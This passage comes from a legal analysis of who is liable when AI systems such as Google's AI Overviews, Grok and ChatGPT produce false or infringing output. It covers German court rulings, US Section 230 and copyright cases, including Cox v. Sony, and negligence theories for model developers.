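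The court instead held Google directly liable. It noted that the overviews answered the query with a "yes", arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used, and gave advice. It put most weight on the claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

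The 2018 ruling rested on two practical reasons, and the court thought neither applied to AI Overviews. One was that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, so it can't investigate what they say. Google could compare its overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone. The other was that people can't use the internet without search engines. The court reasoned that they can use it without AI Overviews, because a list of links already lets them find pages. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered no evidence.

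The point about comparison is stronger than the point about need, because what people need depends on their habits. If most people come to rely on AI answers, a later court could find those answers as essential as the BGH found search in 2018, even though the same party would still be composing them. But comparison works only for systems that write from pages they have just retrieved. A chatbot that answers from its training alone has no list of sources to compare with its sentence about Marsh. Its developer would have to look for evidence elsewhere, as Volokh expects companies to do after a complaint.

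Google also argued that sensible users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied with a rule from press law that a newspaper is liable for a front page that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside would correct the impression, because some people read only the front page. The overviews also made complete statements, and gave no sign that they might be unreliable. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

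The court was less convincing when it distinguished the BGH's autocomplete ruling. It reasoned that an overview formulates an answer, while autocomplete only helps to formulate a question. The two do differ in how much they assert. But the BGH had already called the suggestions Google's own content and still made liability depend on notice, so ownership of the content cannot by itself explain why an overview should be treated more strictly.

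### Notice, and the victim with nobody to sue

After classing Google as a direct interferer, the court didn't strictly need to ask whether anyone had complained. It discussed the question anyway in paragraphs 45 to 47 of the judgment, which determine how far the ruling departs from knowledge-based liability.

In paragraph 45, the court raised the possibility of requiring the operator to examine a statement only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful, but neither adopted nor rejected it. No one disputed that the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form. Even then, Google had not compared the overviews with their sources.

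The court did reject a duty limited to obvious violations. That limit makes sense for search engines, which would otherwise have to investigate strangers' websites, but Google could check its own summary. Google had argued that the complaint didn't reveal an obvious violation, because Google had no way of knowing whether the publishers had dealings with the firms in question. This might have been a good defense under the BGH's test for search engines, or under Feng's proposal to make providers filter only clearly unlawful outputs. Grünecker, a German law firm more sympathetic to Google, suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the part about whose statement the summary was.

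Paragraph 46 gives a further reason against the limit. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those pages did not contain the claims. If Google were liable only when the illegality was obvious, a person harmed by a statement found unlawful only after careful examination would have no adequate way to stop it.

*Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, from the marketing news site PPC Land, summarizes this as a finding that victims would have no legal remedy if courts treated overviews like search results. The court's argument is narrower, because the gap it describes comes from the obviousness requirement, not from waiting for notice. A rule requiring Google to act on every well-founded complaint would close that gap. The court did not need to consider harm that occurs before a complaint, because the publishers had not asked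 for compensation. But its reasoning extends easily to such harm, including the job Marsh lost before she complained.

The court concluded in paragraph 47 that Google was a direct interferer and could rely neither on the DSA's hosting exemption nor on notice and takedown. This fits awkwardly with paragraph 45. If Google is simply the speaker, a complaint should not affect whether it is responsible. If its duty to check begins with a complaint, the law is still treating it partly as an intermediary. Because the publishers would have won on either basis, a later court could cite the judgment to support either direct liability from the first false answer or a notice rule that covers every false statement, not just the obvious ones.

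### The limits of an interim injunction

The judgment is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, which decided on documents and sworn statements without a full trial. German law allows an injunction against anyone who causes an infringement, whether or not they were at fault, so the court did not consider whether Google had been careless. It awarded no damages and did not establish that Google must pay for its model's mistakes. The publishers would generally have to prove intent or negligence to get damages.

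Even if the hosting exemption had applied, it would not by itself have blocked this injunction. As LG München I pointed out, Article 6 of the DSA allows national courts to order a host to end or prevent an infringement. The exemption would matter much more in a suit for damages.

Google won on two of the contested claims. One was about working with a particular debt collector. The court required Google to prove that seriously damaging statements of fact were true, but it didn't think this claim was damaging enough to shift the burden, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The other claim appeared in neither overview. Google argued that the original texts had disappeared after an update to its system, but the court thought the algorithms might produce them again, and Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached.

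Connor (2026) reported on June 12, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, that Google would appeal the ruling, which was not yet final. No appeal decision appears to have been issued by early December.

It is also unclear what "own statement" means if nobody at the company holds the view expressed. The court classed the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects even harsh or poorly reasoned opinions. But the court gave this protection little weight, partly because the opinion rested on false facts and partly because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. Google was therefore responsible for the overview as its own statement, even though the court treated it as only marginally Google's speech when weighing freedom of expression. This is consistent if "own" means only that Google must answer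 for the text. However, it makes the comparison with newspapers uneven, because newspapers are liable for what they publish but also enjoy freedom of expression. Volokh would give AI companies both the liability and the freedom.

### A Berlin court sees a new kind of search result

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, described the same feature very differently. When people asked Google for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, its AI Overviews and its more conversational AI Mode listed cheap imitations and linked to their sellers. A company in a perfume group sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition, and lost.

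EU trademark law applies only to those who use a mark themselves, which means they must act, have some control over how the mark appears, and use it in their own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google did not decisively influence the content of the answers, which depended on what other people had published, and did not influence the choice of sources. It also found that a reasonably attentive user would see AI answers as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to be creating its own content.

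The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in *KI Flash* (2026) that the two rulings need not conflict, because the perfume answers largely stayed within the linked results while the answers about the publishers went beyond them. The legal questions also differed, since a company can be responsible for a false statement about a perfume without using the perfume's name to sell anything. The perfume company had told the court that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice, so the court didn't decide whether such a claim would have succeeded.

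This explains the different outcomes, but not everything the courts wrote. The Berlin judges stated that their view of what users expect would hold even if an AI answer did not expressly refer to its source. The courts also disagreed about control. The Munich court held Google responsible for the overviews because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found it not responsible because it did not steer the results.

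Both descriptions of Google are accurate. It designs the system that composes every answer, but it does not select individual answers. Nobody selects a generative model's individual answers, so a court that required that kind of control in a defamation case would find nobody responsible for a sentence the model made up. The requirement did less harm in the perfume case, because the sellers had made the comparisons on their own websites and the trademark owner could pursue them.

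### Control over the service

Two earlier German rulings also attributed output to the company that ran the service. In August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies the claimant as Campact, a political campaigning association. Campact denied receiving any state money, and the Hamburg regional court granted an injunction in September (LG Hamburg, 2025).

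The Hamburg court held that xAI, as operator of the @grok account, was responsible for the posts because it had adopted them as its own by presenting them there. The court expected users to give the posts particular weight, even though software wrote them, because Grok described its statements as based on facts. The order is a weak precedent because its reasoning on attribution takes two sentences, there was no oral hearing, and xAI did not respond to the claim. The post was also public and still online, so it resembled a forum post more than most chatbot answers do.

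OpenAI did contest the question in a copyright case that another chamber of the Munich court decided in November 2025. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official report of the judgment, concerns the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced with some changes when lawyers for the collecting society GEMA asked for them. OpenAI argued that the user who enters a prompt creates the output and is responsible for it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

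The Munich Regional Court held that the operators of the model controlled the infringing act. According to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the training data, determined the system's architecture, and built and operated the system, while the prompts merely triggered its output. Control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but simple prompts, such as a request for a song's chorus, aren't enough.

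*GEMA v. OpenAI* shows that a court can attribute a model's output to the company even when someone else wrote the words. The court did not dispute that Herbert Grönemeyer wrote "Bochum", but copyright liability depends on who made the copy, and OpenAI's control over the system was enough. Direct liability for a false statement may therefore not depend on whether a company can be the author of a sentence that none of its staff has read.

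Besides granting an injunction, the court declared OpenAI liable for damages and ordered it to account for infringements since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, almost two years before GEMA's lawyers sent their warning letter. The court could not have reached that result under a rule that starts liability with a complaint. But this was a copyright claim, and the court dismissed a separate claim, closer to Marsh's, that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. An appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

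Vetrugno's post on an Oxford law faculty blog, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that German courts are converging on liability for AI output, and also cites rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm. That conclusion is premature. The Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because, as PPC Land notes, the overview was not false. The Hamburg order was undefended, and Vetrugno doesn't mention the Berlin decision. The Hamm court based its ruling on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the BGH, which may therefore be the first to give lower courts firmer guidance.

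### A user who asks for the falsehood

The argument for direct liability is easiest to accept when someone asks a neutral question and gets an invented answer. Suppose instead that a user asks, "Did Dr. Marsh sell prescriptions?" and the model says yes. The user raised the accusation but did not assert it. The publishers' case was similar, since the query paired a company's name with the word "scam". Google itself had suggested that word, which strengthens the case against it, but the more general point is that its system affirmed the accusation.

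The case is different if a user tells the chatbot to write a news story in which Marsh sells prescriptions. He supplied the accusation and knows the chatbot wrote the story to his instructions. Reading it does not mislead him, so it harms Marsh's reputation only if he passes it on, and then she can sue him. Because another person is involved, neither the main premise of direct liability nor the gap that worried the Munich court is present. If the developer is liable at all, it is for helping the user, which is secondary liability.

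The exception for provoked outputs in *GEMA v. OpenAI* would fit this case, though it is unclear how much provocation it requires. GEMA won even though its lawyers ran some of their queries through customized versions of ChatGPT set up as lyrics experts, with instructions describing them as able to reproduce every song correctly and in full. A user who merely encourages a chatbot to be confident therefore probably doesn't take over responsibility for what it then makes up.

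### An accurate summary of a false source

Suppose instead that a blog falsely reports that Marsh sold prescriptions, and an AI Overview summarizes the blog accurately. Most of the Munich court's reasons would no longer apply. The false claim appears in a source, Marsh can sue the blogger, and comparing the overview with the blog would show that they match. Google would probably learn of the error only when Marsh complained. Google is then much like a bookshop that sells a libelous book, and the usual reasons for imposing liability only after notice apply to it.

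LG München I may nevertheless have been willing to impose direct liability in a case close to this one. Google had submitted customer reviews complaining about the publisher's service, and the court accepted that some of the prohibited claims might have come from them, including the claim that the publisher did not unlock digital content customers had paid for. The court still held Google responsible, because the overview had turned scattered complaints into general statements that no review contained in those words, and because reviews by unknown users did not prove the statements true.

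That reasoning is persuasive when the summary drops the attribution. "Some customers complain that they never received access" is a claim about reviews, which Google can check by reading them. "The company does not unlock paid content" is a claim about the company, and it goes further than any of the evidence behind it. A rule that ignored this difference would make the operator responsible for the accuracy of every web page its model summarizes, even when the summary correctly attributes each claim. The Berlin court's approach has the opposite fault, because it would treat both sentences as search results.

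A summary can also be false even when every source is true, as when Microsoft's software merged information about Jeffery Battle and his convicted namesake. No source had accused Battle of anything, so his case resembles that of the Munich publishers. A similar difficulty arises under Section 230, where immunity depends on who created or developed the information.

### A developer whose model someone else deploys

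In all of these German cases, the company that developed the model, or another firm in its group, also offered the service to the public. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether responsibility came from developing the model or from offering the service, and their reasons support different answers when unrelated companies do each.

Suppose a hospital licenses a model for a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot tells a patient that Marsh lost her license. The Hamburg court's reason applies to the hospital, which presents the answers under its own name. The Munich court relied partly on Google's decision to offer the feature, which also fits the hospital, and partly on Google's influence over the algorithms, which fits the developer better. It also referred to Google as a "provider" under the EU's AI Act. That term covers a company that develops a model and puts it on the market,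 but it can also cover one that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name, so it doesn't settle whether the output is the developer's speech or the hospital's.

Feng's practical reasons for placing the duty on business customers apply to the hospital too. The hospital can also supply the documents that the chatbot answers from and check its answers against them, while the developer may see neither. If the law treats the sentence as the hospital's statement, Marsh can sue the hospital, and her need for a remedy is no longer a reason to treat the sentence as the developer's statement too.

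Open-weight models bring the gap back, because if an anonymous person runs a downloaded copy and it defames Marsh, the developer may be the only party she can find. But the developer did not offer that service, present the answer or have any way to see it. Marsh may deserve some form of compensation because she has nobody else to sue, but that doesn't make the answer the developer's speech.

Copyright liability can arise earlier than defamation liability. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court held that a model whose parameters had memorized the lyrics was an unlawful copy, regardless of what the chatbot displayed. On that view, a developer can infringe copyright by training a model, even if another company deploys it. Defamation has no equivalent, because nobody has read anything about Marsh when training ends. Any claim she has against a developer that only trained the model has to be about how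 carefully the developer did its work.

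## The case for shielding developers unless they intend the harm

If developers were liable after notice, a cautious company would block much of what people complain about, as the Fourth Circuit predicted for hosts in *Zeran*, because complaints are easy to make and take staff time to check. Liability after notice seems a modest demand in Marsh's case, since she can prove in a few minutes that she still has her license. But a developer with millions of users would also hear from people who dislike true statements about themselves, and from people like Grybniak, whose complaints take a lawyer to assess. For a chatbot, the blocked statements could include accurate warnings about bad doctors.

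Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023), in *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, report a further worry that a company might stop collecting users' frequent corrections of its chatbot if each one could later serve as proof of what the company knew. They concede that a court could treat stopping as willful blindness.

The alternative is to protect a developer from liability unless it intended the harm. Copyright law now has a rule like this for companies whose customers infringe. Section 230 would go further, because its protection depends on who created the information, regardless of what the company knew or intended.

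### Whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's information

Section 230 protects a service only from claims about information from "another information content provider", so anyone who applies it to a chatbot has to identify that other provider. Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak point to the third parties who supplied the inputs, but write only that AI companies can "perhaps" rely on the section to the extent that outputs derive entirely from such inputs. In a footnote, they quote a bolder article that Miers published earlier in 2023, which compared ChatGPT to the "additional comments" box on Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. The Ninth Circuit had held that the site could be liable for questions about sex and family status that it made users answer, but not for what they typed into the open box. On this comparison, ChatGPT is an equally neutral tool that responds to whatever the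 user chose to ask, with an answer consisting entirely of third-party information from the web.

The claim about third-party information is the weakest part of the argument. Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak's own main example is Mark Walters, a radio host. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters, it replied that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak describe the summary as pure fiction. Walters sued over the accusation, which did not appear anywhere on the web, even though every word in the summary probably did.

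The statute's definition of a content provider also includes the phrase "in whole or in part", so a company can lose the immunity without being the only author. A federal court in California applied this definition in *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), a ruling collected in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2025). LiveRamp had allegedly compiled data about people's activities into profiles and sold them. The court treated LiveRamp as the profiles' content provider, even though the raw material came from elsewhere.

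Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, reads it the same way. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes his 2023 statement that the law protects a service only if it did not contribute to creating the content, and that when ChatGPT creates it, "Section 230 will not be a defense." His reading fits the statute's text, although a legislator's comment 27 years after the vote doesn't bind any court.

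Read literally, "in part" would also include a forum that corrects a user's spelling, so the Ninth Circuit asks whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. This test leaves room for a narrower version of Miers's argument. If a chatbot accurately reports what a blog alleged about Marsh and attributes the allegation to the blog, the libel came from the blogger, even though the software wrote the sentence. Section 230 might well cover that answer, but it is hard to see how it could cover an allegation the chatbot invented.

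Brown raises the possibility that the chatbot itself is the other content provider. But the statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity", and software is neither in the ordinary legal sense. This reading would also leave Marsh with a wrongdoer she could not sue.

Miers has since abandoned the broader argument. She told Brown that chatbots generate speech expressing their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the companies at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She now thinks generative AI will eventually need its own immunity, which would require new legislation.

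### AI that moderates and AI that writes

Most of the American rulings concern AI on social networks, and they depend on what the AI did. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in Northern California held that X did not lose its Section 230 immunity by using AI to moderate content. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the court found no authority for the opposite view. Congress passed Section 230 partly to protect moderation, and software that removes a post adds nothing to what the user wrote.

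The same court has been less protective when a company's software helps make the content. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court refused to dismiss *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook, because Meta's tools had shaped the advertisements' appearance and optimized them to engage users.

*Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) went further, because Meta's software allegedly generated some of the fraudulent advertising. Swindlers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure people into buying a Chinese penny stock, then sold their own shares at the inflated price. One advertisement appeared to show a Bank of America strategist promoting a free training group that promised daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The plaintiffs alleged that the swindlers used Meta's own tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which generates text and images for advertisers.

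*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a test that influenced Judge Richard Seeborg. A Reuters journalist asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement aimed at people interested in making 10 percent a week. The tool produced one and added new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", followed by a promise of steady weekly income. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the swindlers had provided everything unlawful. Seeborg replied that Section 230 lets a service structure its users' information but not create it. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the new lines without the swindlers' prompts, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

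On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), a case about the same kind of fraud, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. The plaintiffs, financial professionals whose likenesses the swindlers had used, complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg held that tools for spreading content were "content neutral on their own" and that Section 230 therefore barred the claim. The two orders suggest that a user's prompt doesn't preserve a company's immunity for what its software then adds. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) writes that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model produces.

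The *Bouck* plaintiffs also had to show that Meta knew of the fraud. Seeborg accepted that general knowledge of scams would not normally be enough, but he called these advertisements "facially ridiculous" and thought a jury could infer actual knowledge because they had passed Meta's review. Meta answered that software did the reviewing, which Seeborg found "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use it. Tushnet objects that the ruling penalizes a company for having automated review instead of none, which is close to the incentive Congress passed Section 230 to remove.

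Even so, *Bouck* is weak authority. Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true, and his order binds no other court. In June he dismissed the case on another ground, a 1998 federal law that bars securities class actions under state law. He reasoned that this was a securities case if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, which was the same argument that had defeated Meta's immunity.

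The Third Circuit reads immunity more narrowly than Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), it held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a child. A court that treats recommending a video as TikTok's own act is unlikely to attribute a sentence newly written by an AI model to someone other than the developer.

None of these cases involved a chatbot's answer to a question. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found no court that had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative output. It discusses *Wolf River v. Google*, in which a company alleges that an AI Overview made claims about it that appeared nowhere on the internet and cited sources that did not support them. The Munich publishers made a similar allegation. OpenAI defeated Walters's claim in 2025, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the court applied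 ordinary principles of fault and damages. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that a Delaware court had let Robby Starbuck's suit against Google proceed. He alleges that Google's software portrayed him as a child rapist and a white-collar criminal. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content of this kind.

### How copyright came to require intent

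Section 230 doesn't apply to copyright, where the DMCA's safe harbors matter only if a company would otherwise be liable. American courts have long disagreed about when a company is liable for its customers' infringement.

In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), two film companies sued Sony because customers used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programs. The Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling a machine "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a program to watch later. Fred Rogers, the children's television host, testified in favor of letting families record his show (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Under *Sony*, a court may not infer that a company intended infringement just because it sold a product knowing that some customers would misuse it.

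*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies that distributed file-sharing software with both lawful and infringing uses. The companies had sought out former users of Napster, an earlier service that had closed after losing in court. Their advertising revenue rose as more people used the software, and they had not tried to filter out infringing files. The Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, and takes active steps to do so, is liable for the infringement that follows. The lack of filters helped prove this aim but would not have been enough by itself.

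Since 1971, lower courts had also held liable anyone who knew of infringing activity and materially contributed to it. This knowledge-based test governed liability after notice for companies outside the safe harbors until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to infringe copyrights. Cox sent warnings and temporarily suspended service, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. In the same period, it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages but upheld Cox's contributory liability because Cox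 had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Thomas wrote that a provider is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses.

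Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, but found that Cox had not intended to aid infringement, because it couldn't tell which person on a shared connection was responsible. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could without liability sell a connection to a customer who says a competitor cut him off for piracy. She also thought the ruling made the DMCA's safe harbor obsolete for internet providers. Thomas replied that the DMCA creates defenses and does not itself make anyone liable.

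Knowledge alone is therefore no longer enough to make a company liable for contributing to other people's copyright infringement, however specific the notice. Ochoa expects copyright owners to argue that specific knowledge shows an intent to induce. Thomas's opinion doesn't support that unless the company also took active steps to promote infringement, though Ochoa notes that one court has already distinguished the case on what he considers tenuous grounds. *Cox* also doesn't change vicarious liability, so a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it can still be liable without knowing about it. Trademark law still has a knowledge rule much like the one the Court rejected, because the Court did not mention it in *Cox*.

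*Cox* quickly affected AI lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their claims of material contribution, and that the judge then refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) predicts that most similar claims will fail, since a model that can create non-infringing works is not good for "nothing but infringement". Midjourney, an image-generation company sued by film and television studios, argues that *Cox* also defeats the studios' contributory claim, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

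### When the developer itself makes the copy

These rules protect a company only from liability for someone else's infringement. A direct infringer is liable without knowledge or intent, as Ochoa stresses, and *Cox* doesn't change that. If a chatbot prints a song's lyrics, the copyright owner can argue that the developer made the copy, as GEMA did successfully in Munich. If that argument succeeds, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the model has many lawful uses or that it never encouraged infringement. MLex draws a similar distinction for *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs object to Meta's own use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, whereas the music companies objected to what Cox's subscribers did with it.

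*Cox* therefore protects the developers of almost all general-purpose models if a court thinks the user who wrote the prompt made the copy, but it is irrelevant if the court thinks the developer did. The developer of an open-weight model has a better claim to protection for what users generate than a company that runs its own chatbot and produces each answer on its own computers. Like Sony with the Betamax, the open-weight developer hands over a product and plays no part in how people use it.

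Developers also have more control than internet providers. The Court described Cox as unable to directly control how people used its service. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), published three weeks before the ruling, argued that AI companies can prevent infringing outputs by removing copyrighted works from their training data. But Thomas's test makes no exception for companies with more control, so this difference matters mainly for deciding who made the copy.

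Defamation raises the same issue. When the clinic asks a neutral question and the chatbot falsely accuses Marsh of a crime it made up, the developer hasn't helped anyone else do wrong, so a rule about when accomplices are liable doesn't apply.

### The case for a new immunity

If existing law doesn't protect developers from such claims, Congress or the courts still could. Volokh, who favors liability, gives two arguments for protecting developers.

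The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* suggests that the strongest argument for shielding developers may be that an AI answer is a useful first stab at research, which the user can then check. The law already protects some tentative accusations for this reason. A person who suspects that a neighbor is beating his children can tell the police without fear of a libel suit, even if the suspicion is careless, because it is the police's job to investigate.

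Volokh's main reply is that many users will not investigate. A patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice has little reason to check, because she can choose another doctor. She loses almost nothing by doing so, but many such decisions together can ruin the doctor. Volokh also expects people to check less as the programs become more reliable. The existing privileges also come with safeguards that AI answers lack, such as penalties for lying, a hearing at which the accused can respond, or a limit on who may receive the accusation.

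The second argument, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, concerns the combined cost of many lawsuits. Even a company that wins has to pay for its defense, and juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was possible. Insurers might refuse to cover the risk, which rich companies could bear but new competitors could not. Companies might also restrict their models' output about real people, including true statements. A reporter can take extra care over one story and usually knows whether its subject is a public figure, but a model may be unable to distinguish public figures from private people. Precautions meant to protect private people could therefore also soften its answers about politicians.

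Volokh takes these costs seriously but answers that manufacturers in other industries have made the same complaint about liability for defective designs. Courts have generally allowed such claims anyway, reasoning that injured people should not have to pay for innovation and that the threat of liability encourages safer products. He thinks it is hard to decide whether to allow them for defamation, where the injury is to reputation and the precautions can suppress speech.

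His cost argument applies mainly to negligence claims, which require a court to decide how the developer should have designed the model. It is weaker against a duty to stop repeating a falsehood that the company has already seen disproved. An immunity with an exception for intent might not reduce legal fees much either, since plaintiffs would allege intent and ask to see the company's internal messages. Even Section 230 now offers less protection from the cost of being sued. According to *Section 230 stories* (Masnick and Beadon, 2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled in August that the law is a defense against liability, not an immunity from suit. Masnick thinks the ruling takes away the law's greatest benefit, which was ending bad cases early.

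Any such immunity would also have to define intent. In tort law, people intend the results they want and those they know are substantially certain to follow from what they do. Sotomayor relied on this definition in *Cox*. Suppose a developer has Marsh's proof, sees that its model repeats the accusation whenever someone asks about her, and leaves the model as it is. Under the tort definition, a court could find that the developer intended the next repetition, so in a clear case the immunity would protect it no more than Volokh's notice rule does. Under the *Cox* majority's definition, the developer would be safe even if it agreed with her proof and did nothing, because it didn't encourage anyone to defame Marsh and its chatbot has plenty of lawful uses.

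That result is easier to accept when a user sets out to produce the falsehood. Miers told Brown that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Marsh can sue a user who tricks a chatbot into writing a falsehood and then publishes it, and the developer's position is much like Sony's when someone misused a Betamax. But Miers's condition that the safeguards be reasonable concerns the company's care rather than its intent.

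## The case for a duty of care that does not wait for knowledge

To decide whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable, a court has to examine how the company designed, tested and released its model. Some lawyers and legislators think this examination should settle the whole case. On their view, the court should decide whether the company could reasonably have built a model that was less likely to produce the sentence accusing Marsh, and it matters little whether anyone at the company knew of the sentence.

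Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, describe the hosting rules as legislators' choice, from the 1990s onward, not to hold digital services liable for failing to anticipate harm. Carmakers never received such an exemption, so a company that sells cars with bad brakes can't defend itself by pointing out that no driver had complained yet.

### Negligence, design defects and strict liability

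The best-known definition of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the harm one should expect without it (B < P × L).

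Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model invents misconduct about one doctor in a thousand, which makes 1,000 false accusations among a million doctors. An automatic recheck would catch 800 of them and cost $4 million a year. If the average accusation does $10,000 of harm, counting the many that nobody reads, the recheck prevents $8 million of harm, and leaving it out is negligent. A second recheck that costs another $4 million and catches 100 more would prevent only $1 million of harm, so the developer may leave it out. Juries rarely see figures this neat, and usually just decide what a reasonable company would have done.

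The developer in this example has only general knowledge, since it knows that its model defames some doctors but not which ones. In *Viacom*, that kind of knowledge did not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor. In negligence law, the same knowledge is the reason the developer has to act, because the harm only needs to be of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. A developer that never ran the tests is in the same position if a reasonable developer would have run them.

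A design defect claim focuses more on the product than on the company's conduct. In 1997 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted a test under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. Marsh would point to the recheck as the alternative design and would have to show that it was feasible when the company released the product.

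Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. If a bottling plant with excellent inspection ships a cracked bottle that explodes, the bottler is liable because the bottle was not made as intended. The false sentence about Marsh looks more like a predictable result of the model's design than like a cracked bottle. Although the developer meant the model to tell the truth, the false answer came from the same parameters and procedure as the true ones, whereas a cracked bottle differs from the rest of its batch. The court must therefore again ask whether a better design was available.

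Some proposals would go further and drop the need for a defect. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted two model bills for American states. One would classify the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The other would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or defect. This second bill would not help Marsh, because losing one job would not count as catastrophic harm.

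### Why a complaint comes too late

If fifty of the 1,000 doctors find out what the model tells people about them and complain, the company corrects fifty accusations under a notice rule. The recheck would stop 800, including accusations against doctors who never learn of them. Only the company can make that change, because Marsh has no access to the model and the clinic sees just one answer, so it can't tell how often such answers are wrong. A company that owes nothing until someone complains also has less reason to look for errors before release.

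Under a duty of care, complaints still matter as evidence of what the company should foresee. Once Jeffery Battle had complained, for instance, reasonable care would have required Microsoft to consider a remedy for mix-ups between namesakes in general. Kretschmer and colleagues expect liability to push companies to acquire knowledge more broadly, since they would have to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain those systems after a breach.

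Volokh's negligence theory is the most detailed application of these ideas to defamation. He also suggests that software could check whether the quotations it attributes to real sources exist in its training data. The Volokh Conspiracy concedes that some claims would fail because the proposed alternative was technically infeasible or would spoil useful features of the product. It also suggests looking at whether a company considered the risk at all. OpenAI's 100-page 2023 report on GPT-4 listed dangers such as encouraging self-harm and helping to plan violence, but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. Volokh cites a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury counted as evidence of a design defect.

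This evidence is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI's report did discuss the model's tendency to make things up, and work on factual accuracy protects reputations even when no one calls it libel prevention. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that a company had measured false accusations against real people, found a cheap way to reduce them and not used it.

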